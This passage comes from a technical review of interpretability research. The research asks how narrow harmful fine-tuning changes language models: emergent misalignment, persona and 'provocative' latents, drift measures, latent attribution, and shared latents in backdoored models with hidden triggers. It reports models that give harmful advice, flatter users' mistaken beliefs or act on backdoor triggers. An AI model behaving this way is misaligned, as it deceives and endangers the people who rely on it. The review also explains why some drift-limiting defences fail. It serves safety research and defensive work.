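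Here P projects a vector onto the direction of δ_j. If that direction is (1, 0), the original activation is (2, 5), and the fine-tuned model's activation is (6, 7), then the new activation is (2, 7).

They did this for three models that had learned false facts. In all three, the loss on the training data rose clearly, and by much more than when they replaced comparable random directions. On ordinary pretraining text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, about as much as with random directions. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that restoring any direction disrupted the model. They did not run this test on any of the emergently misaligned models, so the case for overfitting is stronger for false facts than for harmful advice.

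Mixing in unrelated data should also help, because a model that predicts baking words everywhere will make mistakes on that data during training. Adding 4,000 samples of pretraining text to 40,000 documents about a false fact substantially reduced the traces. When half of the data was unrelated, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. However, the models also became less likely to treat the false facts as true. This effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where even the smallest mixture removed the traces.

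This weaker learning makes the result harder to interpret, since a model that has learned less should also show weaker traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by adjusting the training until the models showed the trained behaviour about equally often. Their models had 1 billion parameters and harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Making half of the training data unrelated substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two and changed it little in four. Results from a second method, which translates activations directly into tokens, showed a moderate tendency towards weaker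 traces in the models trained on mixed data. So unrelated data does not reliably remove the traces, and some of the reduction that Minder and colleagues saw may have come from weaker learning.

In the mixing experiment most relevant to this view, Minder and colleagues retrained emergently misaligned models on a mixture of harmful advice and ordinary chat. The traces became weaker, but the agent that used them still did better than the chat-only agent did with 50 questions. Misalignment fell only slightly in some domains and persisted in all of them. The misalignment rate depended far more on whether the advice was about finance, sport or medicine than on the mixing.

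When the training data became more varied, the traces weakened but the misalignment hardly changed. This supports the view in part, because it suggests that much of what the lens detects is probably not what makes the model misbehave. But the misalignment can't be merely a side effect of uniform data, since it persisted with the more varied data.

### What harmless fine-tuning changes

Harmless training can change many features too. Chopra's four harmless fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B changed SAE latent values far more than raw activations. To see which latents were affected, Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original model's activations a typical distance along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. For the directions that switched unusually many latents, a language model sorted the most affected latents into seven groups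 by their descriptions.

Latents for computer code made up 40% of the affected latents at layer 22 after training on logical inference and 25% after training on school mathematics, though neither task involves programming. At layer 7, half of the latents affected by mathematics training, such as those for particular people or places, had no apparent connection to any of the model's skills. Chopra concludes that supervised fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features whatever the task.

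The general conclusion is plausible, but the percentages come from very few latents. Chopra kept ten per unusual direction, so "40%" means four latents out of ten. Chopra also doesn't report what share of the whole dictionary concerns code. If a quarter of all latents do, one would expect 25% by chance. The percentages also vary with the size of the dictionary. After training on software tools, the share of unrelated latents at layer 22 was 42.5% with 16,000 latents but 12% with 262,000. Some of the apparent collateral damage may therefore come from small dictionaries that combine several meanings in one latent.

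Chopra also argues that safety training is a special case because, unlike the other tasks, it disturbed 30 latents at layer 7 but only 10 at layer 22. But these totals are ten times the number of unusual directions at each layer (three at layer 7 and one at layer 22), so they are weak evidence that training on refusals changes a model's internals in a distinctive way.

Even with these limits, the experiment is a reason for caution when interpreting studies of models trained on insecure code. If training on arithmetic can change code latents, a change in a code latent after training on insecure code may be caused by neither the security flaws nor the programming.

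### Subtracting the effect of harmless training

The most direct reply to this view is to subtract the feature shifts in a benign fine-tune from those in the harmful one. Vetter and colleagues did this with matched controls, so the topic of the training data alone can't easily explain the persona latents they found.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show what can go wrong without such controls. They trained backdoored versions of a small Qwen model and, for each one, a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods looks for tokens that the model's weights learned to respond to during fine-tuning. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, which looked like a successful detection, but the trigger ranked just as high in the control. The model had learned to respond to a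 phrase that occurred often in its training data, regardless of the phrase's purpose. Refusal words also looked like a sign of one backdoor until the researchers checked the control.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used 104 benign fine-tunes as controls, with the same prompts, subject and format as harmful ones. Their overall misalignment score changed by −0.023 on average, so training on the same topics and formats did not generally make models misaligned. The one clear exception was a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code, whose score rose by 0.275, while no other control's rose by more than 0.090. For that model, training on code of any kind may explain part of the misalignment that seemed to come from insecure code. These scores measure only behaviour, and a benign fine-tune can behave well even if many of its features have changed.

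Subtraction doesn't remove everything that narrow training adds. If the harmful answers are all brief and confident while the correct ones are cautious, the difference in style remains. More importantly, all the harmful examples give bad advice, so a model could lower its loss with a constant push towards bad advice, just as the cake model could with a constant push towards baking. Such a push would be both a mark of narrow training and a cause of misalignment, so "narrow training" and "malice" are not always competing explanations. Soligo and colleagues found that different emergently misaligned fine-tunes converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, as one would expect if they all learned such a push.

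### Testing what the changed features do

Another reply is that a feature's effects can show whether it matters, whatever caused it to change. If a latent only represented the training topic, steering with it should make the model talk about that topic without making it malicious. Steering with some of the latents that Vetter and colleagues chose by meaning did make the model malicious.

*BLOCK-EM* describes a more demanding test. The researchers found 20 latents by comparing a model trained on bad financial advice with the original model. They then penalised changes in these latents while fine-tuning on other kinds of harmful data. Emergent misalignment fell in every domain, which would be hard to explain if the latents represented only finance. In one setting, the penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21%, but the model learned its narrow task about as well as it did without the penalty,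 so the penalty probably did not work simply by preventing learning. The remaining misalignment, about half of the original amount, must depend on something other than the penalised changes.

Topic and harm can still be hard to separate. Kassem and colleagues steered emergently misaligned models with their toxic-persona latents while the models answered unrelated questions. Steering the model trained on financial advice produced speculative investment tips, which are both harmful and on the training topic. Steering the model trained on medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions or general harm instead of medical advice. The second result is better evidence that the latent represents more than the training topic.

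Supporters of the persona view also point out that harmful latents work in the original model, which was not trained on the narrow data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kassem and colleagues found that latents for false facts work there too. The original model's output correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but affirmed it when the researchers added the direction of the cake latent. The later layers could act on the direction because they already represented cakes, ovens and temperatures, not because the model already believed the claim.

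Steering the original model with a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction represented a disposition the model already had. Persona directions fixed before any harmful training, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, are better evidence because the training data can't have shaped them.

### Findings that the replies protect

Comparisons with aligned models and steering experiments both link the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o to misalignment, and similar evidence links Vetter and colleagues' most effective persona latents to it. Narrow training may have strengthened these latents, but they do not just reflect its topic.

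The replies give much less support to findings about the overall amount of change. A large drift, a long list of shifted latents or an easily readable activation difference could each come from harmless training on a uniform dataset. Giordani's evidence that insecure-code models return towards the base model has the same weakness, because he had no secure-code model for comparison. Harmful fine-tuning does weaken refusal, which matters for safety, but training on school mathematics also weakens it, so weaker refusal is not a specific sign of harmful data.

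Controls and steering also do not show how easy it would be to find a harmful change that arose in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of chat training when they compared three chat models with their base versions. But traces of narrow training were so strong that the agent could still identify false facts when the comparison also included all the changes from chat training.

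Szablewski and colleagues instead built their quirks into the preference training that turned the model into an assistant. By most of their measures, the resulting models were among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new "student" models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The activation oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the students, compared with 41.1% in models trained on the quirk directly, even though both showed it about equally often. This may be because the students learned from a model's ordinary writing, which lacks the unnatural style of purpose-made training data. The quirks were harmless and the models small, so the results could differ for larger models with harmful habits.

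## Does the size of a change show how much harm it causes?

Researchers who compare an original model with a harmful fine-tune often rank latents by how much they shifted, or layers by how far they drifted. Such a ranking helps to explain the harm only if the largest changes are also the most important ones, and the five views differ on whether they are. On Giordani's account of erosion, the distance a model has moved back towards its base model measures lost alignment. On the persona view, a small rise in the right latent can matter more than a large rise elsewhere. If most of the change comes from narrow training, the highest-ranked changes should mostly be harmless effects of the training data's topic and format.

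The answer depends on whether researchers measure the drift of the whole activation, movement along one chosen direction, or the shift of a single latent.

### Drift of the whole activation

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning limit how far a model's representations can move, on the assumption that a model close to the original will stay safe. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by training a model on harmful examples while keeping its representations close to the original model's. Between steps 120 and 480, the representations' drift from the original stayed at about 35, while the share of answers that a moderation model classed as harmful rose from 12% to 59%. Training on benign tasks caused more drift than this harmful training did.

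A limit on the distance between the two models' weights failed in the same way. Harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Benign training moved the weights by more than 2.

A limit on how far a model can move from its starting point still allows changes within that distance, including harmful ones. Suppose the original activation is (0, 0) and harm depends only on the second entry. If the activation moves from (35, 0) to (21, 28), its distance from the original stays at 35, because √(21² + 28²) = 35, but the second entry rises from 0 to 28.

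The test deliberately used training that favoured harmful but small changes, so it shows that low drift doesn't guarantee safety. Drift could still correlate with harm in ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't favour small changes.

Drake and Eberstadt found less misalignment in the model whose activations had changed more. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, once with a rank-1 LoRA and once by updating all the weights. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as the LoRA did (154 against 88), and the model wrote insecure code more often, about 10% of the time against 1.4%. But it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the LoRA model. These figures come from single training runs. In four further runs with a rank-32 LoRA, the misalignment rate was 0.3% with the larger drift and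 3.4% with the smaller one.

A small component of the drift distinguished the misaligned model from the others, while the largest component did not. The largest component lay along the direction back towards the base model. In the instruct models, the cosine between the drift and this direction was 0.75–0.80, whether the researchers trained on secure or insecure code and whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. The square of a cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along a direction, so this direction accounted for 56–64% of the drift's squared length. In the insecure-code LoRA model, the cosine between the drift and a misalignment persona direction was only 0.11, so that direction accounted for about 1%.

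This secure-code control, which Giordani's study lacked, is evidence against using movement towards the base model as a measure of harm. Much of that movement may be unrelated to harm, because the researchers trained the models without their usual chat format. Movement along a refusal direction was no better as a measure, since secure code moved the instruct model about twice as far along it as insecure code did (5.3 units against 2.4).

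The strength of a fine-tune partly predicts its side effects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen 24 traits, one at a time, and scored each model on all the others. The more a run changed its target trait, the more it tended to change the other traits (rank correlation 0.45), although the average change in the others was about a quarter as large. Part of the change was the same whatever the target, and in Qwen3.5-9B this common part moved the model's behaviour towards its base model's.

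The size of a change doesn't show whether its side effects are harmful. When Hunter and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make models more cooperative, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84 standard deviations. This was one of the largest harmful side effects of training a benign trait.

### Movement along a trait direction

Since most drift is harmless, researchers often measure only the part that lies along a direction linked to a harmful trait. A common choice is a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like the refusal direction, it comes from a contrast, in this case between answers that show a trait, such as malice, and answers that don't. Projecting the drift onto the vector measures how far fine-tuning moved the model towards the trait.

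Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether this distance tracks behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the model either on health questions with answers that GPT-5 wrote in the character of an evil assistant, or on merely incorrect health advice. Examples that moved the activations further along the "evil" vector led to stronger evil expression. In another model, evil answers appeared only with a trigger. The projection onto the vector and the evil expression rose together when the trigger was present, and otherwise stayed near their starting levels.

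This is an easy test for a persona vector. The evil dataset produced large shifts and strong evil expression, while the incorrect advice produced small shifts and almost no evil expression. Much of the relationship between shift and expression may therefore come from the contrast between the two datasets. Su and colleagues also measured activations on the models' answers, so a high projection may partly reflect the malicious text itself, as well as whatever disposition produced it. They present the relationship in graphs, without a correlation coefficient, and describe the evidence as correlational.

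*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers built twenty training sets, with five levels of wrongness in each of four domains. Before any fine-tuning, they ran each set through Qwen2.5-7B and projected the activations onto eight trait directions. Within a domain, the dishonesty projection rose with the wrongness of the data, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. They then pooled all twenty sets and compared the projections with the misalignment measured after fine-tuning:

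| Trait direction | Correlation with misalignment across all twenty sets |
|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 0.05 |
| Overconfidence | 0.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.78 |

The dishonesty projection fails in the pooled comparison partly because its baseline differs between domains. Suppose it runs from −2 for accurate sports advice to −1 for the most inaccurate, and from 0.5 to 1.5 for financial advice. In each domain, a higher projection means worse data, but the worst sports advice still scores below good financial advice. In the real sports data, the projection similarly rose as the advice became more inaccurate but never reached zero. A projection can therefore rank datasets within one domain without providing a threshold that works across domains.

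Machiavellianism did much better, but the researchers compared several traits, and it might not come first in another model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* used seven trait directions to detect misaligned fine-tunes. When the researchers pooled the models and dropped the least useful traits one at a time, honesty was the last one left. But the best set of three traits varied between models, and no trait was in every model's best set. Although one study measures the training data and the other the fine-tuned model, they suggest that a researcher can't choose one trait in advance and expect it to predict harm in every model.

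Drake and Eberstadt's models offer a cleaner comparison, because the training data stayed the same and only the fine-tuning method changed:

| Method, trained on insecure code | Cosine of drift with the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.1% |

Here, movement towards or away from the persona ranks the models correctly, but total drift does not. The rank-1 model moved about 15 units towards the persona and the fully fine-tuned model moved about 16 units away from it, so without the sign their scores would be almost equal.

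The sign of the cosine is less reliable than the ranking of the models. The table's cosines come from the same answers that the researchers used to find the direction. On 200 answers to other questions, every LoRA model in this group had moved slightly away from the persona (−0.03 to −0.08), and the fully fine-tuned model had moved further away (−0.21). A rule that treated any movement towards the persona as a warning would have missed the misaligned models on those 200 answers.

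The direction also came from misaligned LoRA models, which gives LoRA an advantage in the comparison. In a related test, Drake and Eberstadt found that the weight changes from LoRA training on insecure code lay along their direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict. They expected a similar result for a persona vector built by Chen's procedure in the original model, but the ratios for that vector were all only between 1.04 and 1.49.

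*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares weight changes with the direction in weight space that most favours misaligned answers. A single first step of training on insecure code aligned with this direction 5–7 times more closely than the complete weight changes of three broadly misaligned models did. A first step on harmless chat also aligned with it more closely than those complete changes. The direction that matters most at the start of training can therefore poorly predict the total weight change in a model that has become harmful.

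Measuring a single direction also misses much of the harm. Drake and Eberstadt took a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice and removed its own persona direction from one band of layers. Its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. About half of the misalignment remained, so a projection onto the persona direction could not have predicted the full rate.

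### How latent attribution works

Researchers can rank latents by how much their activations shift or by their estimated effect on the output. In Vetter and colleagues' models, the size of a latent's shift did not predict how much misalignment resulted from steering with it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, introduces an alternative method that estimates how much a latent contributed to a particular answer.

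Let L be the loss on an answer the model gave to a prompt, h the activation at one token of that prompt, h̄ the average activation over a large set of prompts, and φ_i the direction of latent i. If replacing the projection of h onto φ_i with the projection of h̄ would raise L a lot, latent i was making the answer more probable.

Running the model again for each of two million latents would take too long. The researchers instead use the gradient g, which gives the rate at which L changes as each entry of h changes. Resetting the projection moves it by −(h − h̄) · φ_i, and L changes by approximately that distance times the slope g · φ_i. This gives the attribution:

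δ_i = −(g · φ_i) × ((h − h̄) · φ_i)

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the latent, and the second measures how far the activation along the latent's direction is above its usual level. A latent scores highly only if both factors are large. One gradient calculation gives g for every latent.

Many latents make any fluent answer more probable. To remove them, the researchers take a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt and subtract one attribution from the other. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

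difference = ((g_aligned − g_misaligned) · φ_i) × ((h − h̄) · φ_i)

For example, suppose the activation along a latent's direction is 3 units above its average. The slope of the loss is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned answer. The negative slope means the latent makes the misaligned answer more probable. The attributions are 0.6 for the misaligned answer and −0.3 for the aligned one, a difference of 0.9. The researchers average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers.

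### When the largest shift has no effect

A small invented model shows why this ranking can differ from a ranking by activation shift. Latent A responds to bulleted lists and latent B to hostility, and their directions are perpendicular. The log-odds of a misaligned answer are

m = 2b − 3

where b is the activation of latent B. The activation of latent A does not appear in the formula, so the answer does not depend on it. Fine-tuning raises both latents:

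| | Latent A (lists) | Latent B (hostility) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the original model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activation in the fine-tune | 6 | 2 |
| Activation shift | 5 | 1.5 |
| Change in m per unit of activation | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution to the change in m | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of a misaligned answer if this latent alone returns to its old value | 73% | 12% |

Fine-tuning raises m from −2 to 1, which raises the chance of a misaligned answer from 12% to 73%. Latent A shifted more than three times as far as latent B, but resetting latent A changes nothing, while resetting latent B restores the original behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the two models' activations would see both latents rise with misalignment and could not tell which one caused it.

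Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point. Suppose two entries of an activation are equal on every prompt a researcher has collected. Two models could then produce identical data even though the first model's output depends only on the first entry and the second model's only on the second. Steering the first entry would change only the first model's output. Statistics of activations and outputs therefore can't, in general, determine a latent's effect if steering moves the activation in a way that the prompts never do, however many prompts the researcher adds. A gradient can supply the missing information because it comes from the model's own computation.

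The researchers also tested attribution on four models, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", they ranked latents by a statistical measure of importance. Setting the top latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much as removing the top latent did. Across all the tasks, they used gradients to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Where removal had any effect, these predictions were right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear fit to the activations.

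However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Guo and colleagues found that attribution still predicted the direction of the effect well when they steered a latent by its highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. A gradient can also be near zero because the output has plateaued, even though a large reduction in the latent would change the output. Attribution is therefore better for choosing latents than for measuring the effect of large changes, which researchers still have to test directly.

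### Attribution against activation shift

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied their method to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of one misaligned and one aligned answer, using prompts that sometimes produced each kind. They selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between this model and a separate aligned one.

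The researchers steered with every latent on both lists, subtracting it from the misaligned model or adding it to the aligned one. More of the latents on the attribution list than on the other list changed the rate of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Many of these latents had directions close to those of words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral". Using 148 pairs of answers, the researchers found the same result for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

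Attribution has an advantage over activation shift in this comparison because it estimates the effect of changing a latent, and steering measures the same kind of effect. Its success was still not guaranteed, because the researchers calculated attributions from existing answers and judged steering on new ones, and half of the tests used a model that had played no part in the attribution. They expect activation shift to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, where more of the changes would be unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

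### The provocative latent

The same latent came first by attribution in both models. It also had the strongest effect of any latent on the lists when the researchers added it to an aligned model, increasing misalignment by 53% and unwanted validation of users by 40%. Its direction is close to those of words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unleash" and "evil". In web text it is most active on long political arguments and emotional commentary on public affairs. Steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory writing, often with violent or extreme rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

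One latent drives both problems, which is surprising because flattering a user's mistaken beliefs seems very different from threatening humanity. The link may be exaggeration, since a model that makes every statement more extreme could turn mild agreement into passionate endorsement and a mild complaint into a call for violence. The researchers don't settle on an explanation.

The finding does not fit neatly with a simple persona view. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o responds to morally questionable characters, whereas this latent seems to represent a way of arguing. The web text that activates it is political commentary, not the speech of villains, although a supporter of the persona view could still describe the provocateur as one more character. A single strong push might also exaggerate whatever the model was about to write, even if the two kinds of bad answer normally arise in different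 ways.

### Measuring what fine-tuning contributed

Attribution identifies what caused an answer, which is not quite the same as what fine-tuning changed. Its baseline is an average prompt, so a latent that is equally active in both models can still score highly. This is useful when no original model is available for comparison. To measure the contribution of fine-tuning, a researcher could replace the average h̄ with the original model's activation h_o on the same prompt:

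contribution of the change ≈ ((g_aligned − g_misaligned) · φ_i) × ((h_f − h_o) · φ_i)

This is again shift multiplied by sensitivity, as in the table for latents A and B.

Some studies approximate this product by filtering features first by shift, then by effect. *BLOCK-EM* shortlisted the latents whose activations rose or fell most. Because it treats these shifts as only correlational, it then kept just the latents that caused misalignment when steered in the original model and reduced it when steered the opposite way in the misaligned model. Strongly penalising harmful shifts in these latents alone cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six domains, while performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%. In these models, most of the harm evidently depended on a small part of the total change.

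Overall drift is a poor predictor of harm. Movement towards the base model is little better, since it was just as large in models that stayed aligned. A signed projection onto a trait direction can rank similar fine-tunes of one model by harm, but the threshold and the best choice of trait vary between settings. For single latents, activation shift helps to draw up a shortlist, attribution is better for choosing among two million candidates, and steering or blocking gives the best evidence that a particular change matters.

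## Do different harmful fine-tunes change the same things?

If harmful fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the original model already had, models trained on bad medical advice, insecure code or reckless sports tips should change in similar ways. If it builds new features for each behaviour, the changes should differ as much as the training data do. Researchers have looked for common changes in SAE latents, activation directions, weights and attention heads. Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice have a lot in common in all four, but models trained on insecure code and some backdoored models share much less with the rest.

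### Different datasets raise different latents

The toxic persona latent rose in all of the misaligned GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues compared. The other nine latents on their final list rose in different combinations, depending on the training data. Wang and colleagues call these combinations latent activation signatures, and they found matching differences in behaviour:

| Training data | What sets the signature apart | What sets the behaviour apart |
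|---|---|---|
| Obviously incorrect advice | Latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction | More illegal suggestions and more absurd or satirical answers |
| Subtly incorrect advice | A latent for understatement | Fewer illegal suggestions and fewer absurd answers |
| Insecure code | Least like the other signatures | Fewer factual errors, more talk of control and privacy violations |

The obviously incorrect answers are often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly incorrect ones contain more technical detail. So the latents seem to reflect how the bad advice is given, not only that it is bad. The signatures also partly predict behaviour. When used for steering, the latent for sarcasm in fiction has the strongest effect on absurd answers, and it was more active in the models that gave more of them. However, this comparison used only one training run per dataset,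 and no model's overall pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern that any single latent causes.

The way the latents were selected probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues rank latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models, so a latent that rose in only one would have its increase divided by nine and might not make the shortlist. However, they report that a single misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant latents. They attribute the insecure-code model's unusual profile to how its data were made rather than to anything special about code. GPT-4o wrote the advice for all eight fields by the same procedure, which may be part of the reason the advice models resemble each other.

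### Similar directions can hide different latents

Two fine-tunes can strengthen different latents and still move a model's activations in similar directions. Suppose one strengthens a latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the other strengthens a latent with the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). The fine-tunes share no latent, but the cosine between their shifts is 0.64. Wang and colleagues found that their persona latents do have more similar directions than random latents. Fine-tunes therefore tend to look more alike when compared by the overall direction of their shifts than when compared by latents.

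Like a persona vector, a misalignment direction comes from a contrast between two sets of a model's answers, in this case misaligned and aligned ones. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that the directions from different harmful fine-tunes were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found similar agreement in the activation shifts of three fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how much they had in common, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights. Random adapters are a weak control, however, because harmless fine-tunes on the same kinds of questions might also produce similar shifts.

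The persona directions that the same study took from the original model, four for each of four domains (including code), also have a lot in common. If u₁ to u₄ are perpendicular unit directions for one domain and v₁ to v₄ for another, the overlap is

overlap = (1/4) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

This measure is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are entirely perpendicular. For random sets in a model with 5,120 dimensions, it averages 4/5,120, or 0.0008. Between domains, it averaged 0.51. If a model already represents reckless speakers in much the same way across domains, fine-tuning on different harmful datasets can strengthen the same shared representation.

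Other evidence shows that harmful fine-tunes don't always change the same things. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared misalignment directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models. Besides bad advice and insecure code, the training sets included unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers also rewrote some datasets as programming tasks without changing their content.

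| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

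The direction found after fine-tuning on bad medical advice is more similar to the one for odd musical tastes in the same conversational format than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. Much of the earlier agreement between fine-tunes may therefore come from the format of their datasets. Some of the low cosine similarities could also be due to noise, because changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average, and a direction estimated from fewer misaligned answers is less accurate.

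A steering experiment suggests that the differences between fine-tunes are real. Removing the medical Olmo model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.3%. Removing a direction that represents misalignment in one fine-tune can therefore fail to reduce misalignment in another, or even increase it.

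These results are consistent with the finding that the toxic persona latent rises in all of Wang's misaligned models, because a shared latent can be a small part of two otherwise different shifts. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a LessWrong post, describes such a mixture, attributing 60–80% of the similarity structure among misalignment vectors to a shared component and the rest to components specific to each domain.

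### Latents that backdoors share

Backdoors are a harder test because their triggers and effects can be very different. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studies seven backdoors. When its trigger appears, a backdoored model might comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, repeat a threatening phrase or misjudge the sentiment of a text. One model gives unsafe advice only when the prompt names a certain country, and another refuses to answer without a password.

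The researchers took three of the backdoors in Qwen3-8B (harmful compliance, the password and the threatening phrase) and, for each, listed the ten SAE latents whose activations shifted most, up or down, on prompts containing its trigger. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists. Two random lists of ten from about 65,000 latents would share 0.0015 latents on average, so chance can't explain the overlap.

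They then subtracted each latent's direction from the activations of models with the other four backdoors, which they had not used to select the latents. The table shows how much this reduced each attack's success rate, in percent.

| Latent | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 22 |
| 25828 | 100 | 81 | 0 | 5 |
| 33881 | 44 | 79 | 96 | 42 |
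| 40485 | 68 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 59906 | 30 | 65 | 0 | 3 |

Latent 33881 affects all four backdoors, while the other latents affect only some. The effects are mostly weaker on the backdoor in the last column, which an attacker creates by editing the weights directly instead of by fine-tuning. This suggests that part of what the backdoors share comes from fine-tuning itself.

The latents can also produce some of the behaviours without a trigger. Adding latent 3459 made the model give the attacker's sentiment label on 89% of clean prompts. But this behaviour is easy to produce, since a probe direction based on yes-and-no questions such as "Are you a malicious model?", like the one Anthropic used on sleeper agents, caused it on every clean prompt. The paper does not report steering with random latents, which would show how much of the effect is specific to this latent.

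Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier that uses ten latents to recognise triggered prompts. They trained it only on the harmful-compliance backdoor, then applied it to the others. Across six models from three families, its average score ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. These averages include the backdoor used for training. Without it, the average for Llama 3.1 8B drops from 0.60 to 0.56, which is little better than chance, while Gemma 3 12B's drops only from 0.81 to 0.79.

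The shared latents probably don't represent malice, because a wrong sentiment label or a needless refusal isn't malicious. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that they act as a switch into whatever mode the attacker has chosen. They might also reflect changes that any training on prompts with a trigger would cause. A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers, like the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, would help distinguish between these explanations.

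The five shared latents had little effect on one kind of backdoor. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli topics and earlier years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever the prompt gave the year as 2027. Only two latents consistently controlled this bias, and both respond to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

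In this case, the original model must already have had features for Hebrew and Israel, since its pretraining text would have included both. Training that strengthens existing features will strengthen different ones when it teaches different behaviours, so a lack of convergence is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning builds new features. Convergence is therefore a fair test of the persona view only for datasets that seem to imply the same kind of character.

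### Weights that several kinds of harm depend on

Features describe what a model computes on particular inputs, while the weights determine those computations for every input. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that support harmful answers. For each weight W, they calculated a score from the loss L on harmful answers:

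I = W × (rate at which L changes with W)

Each weight W has a score I, which is W multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with W. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. For example, if W is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less probable. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks.

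In Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful answers, even to jailbreak prompts. Removing weights chosen using requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the weights chosen using malware requests overlapped substantially with those chosen using requests about physical harm, but a set chosen using harmful requests had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

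To study emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues removed such weights before fine-tuning. The model still learned the narrow bad behaviour but became less misaligned on other topics. In most cases, removing weights found using one domain also reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. This is strong evidence that different harmful fine-tunes rely on some of the same existing parts of the model. Removing weights beforehand also avoids a problem with removing persona directions during training, which prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour at all.

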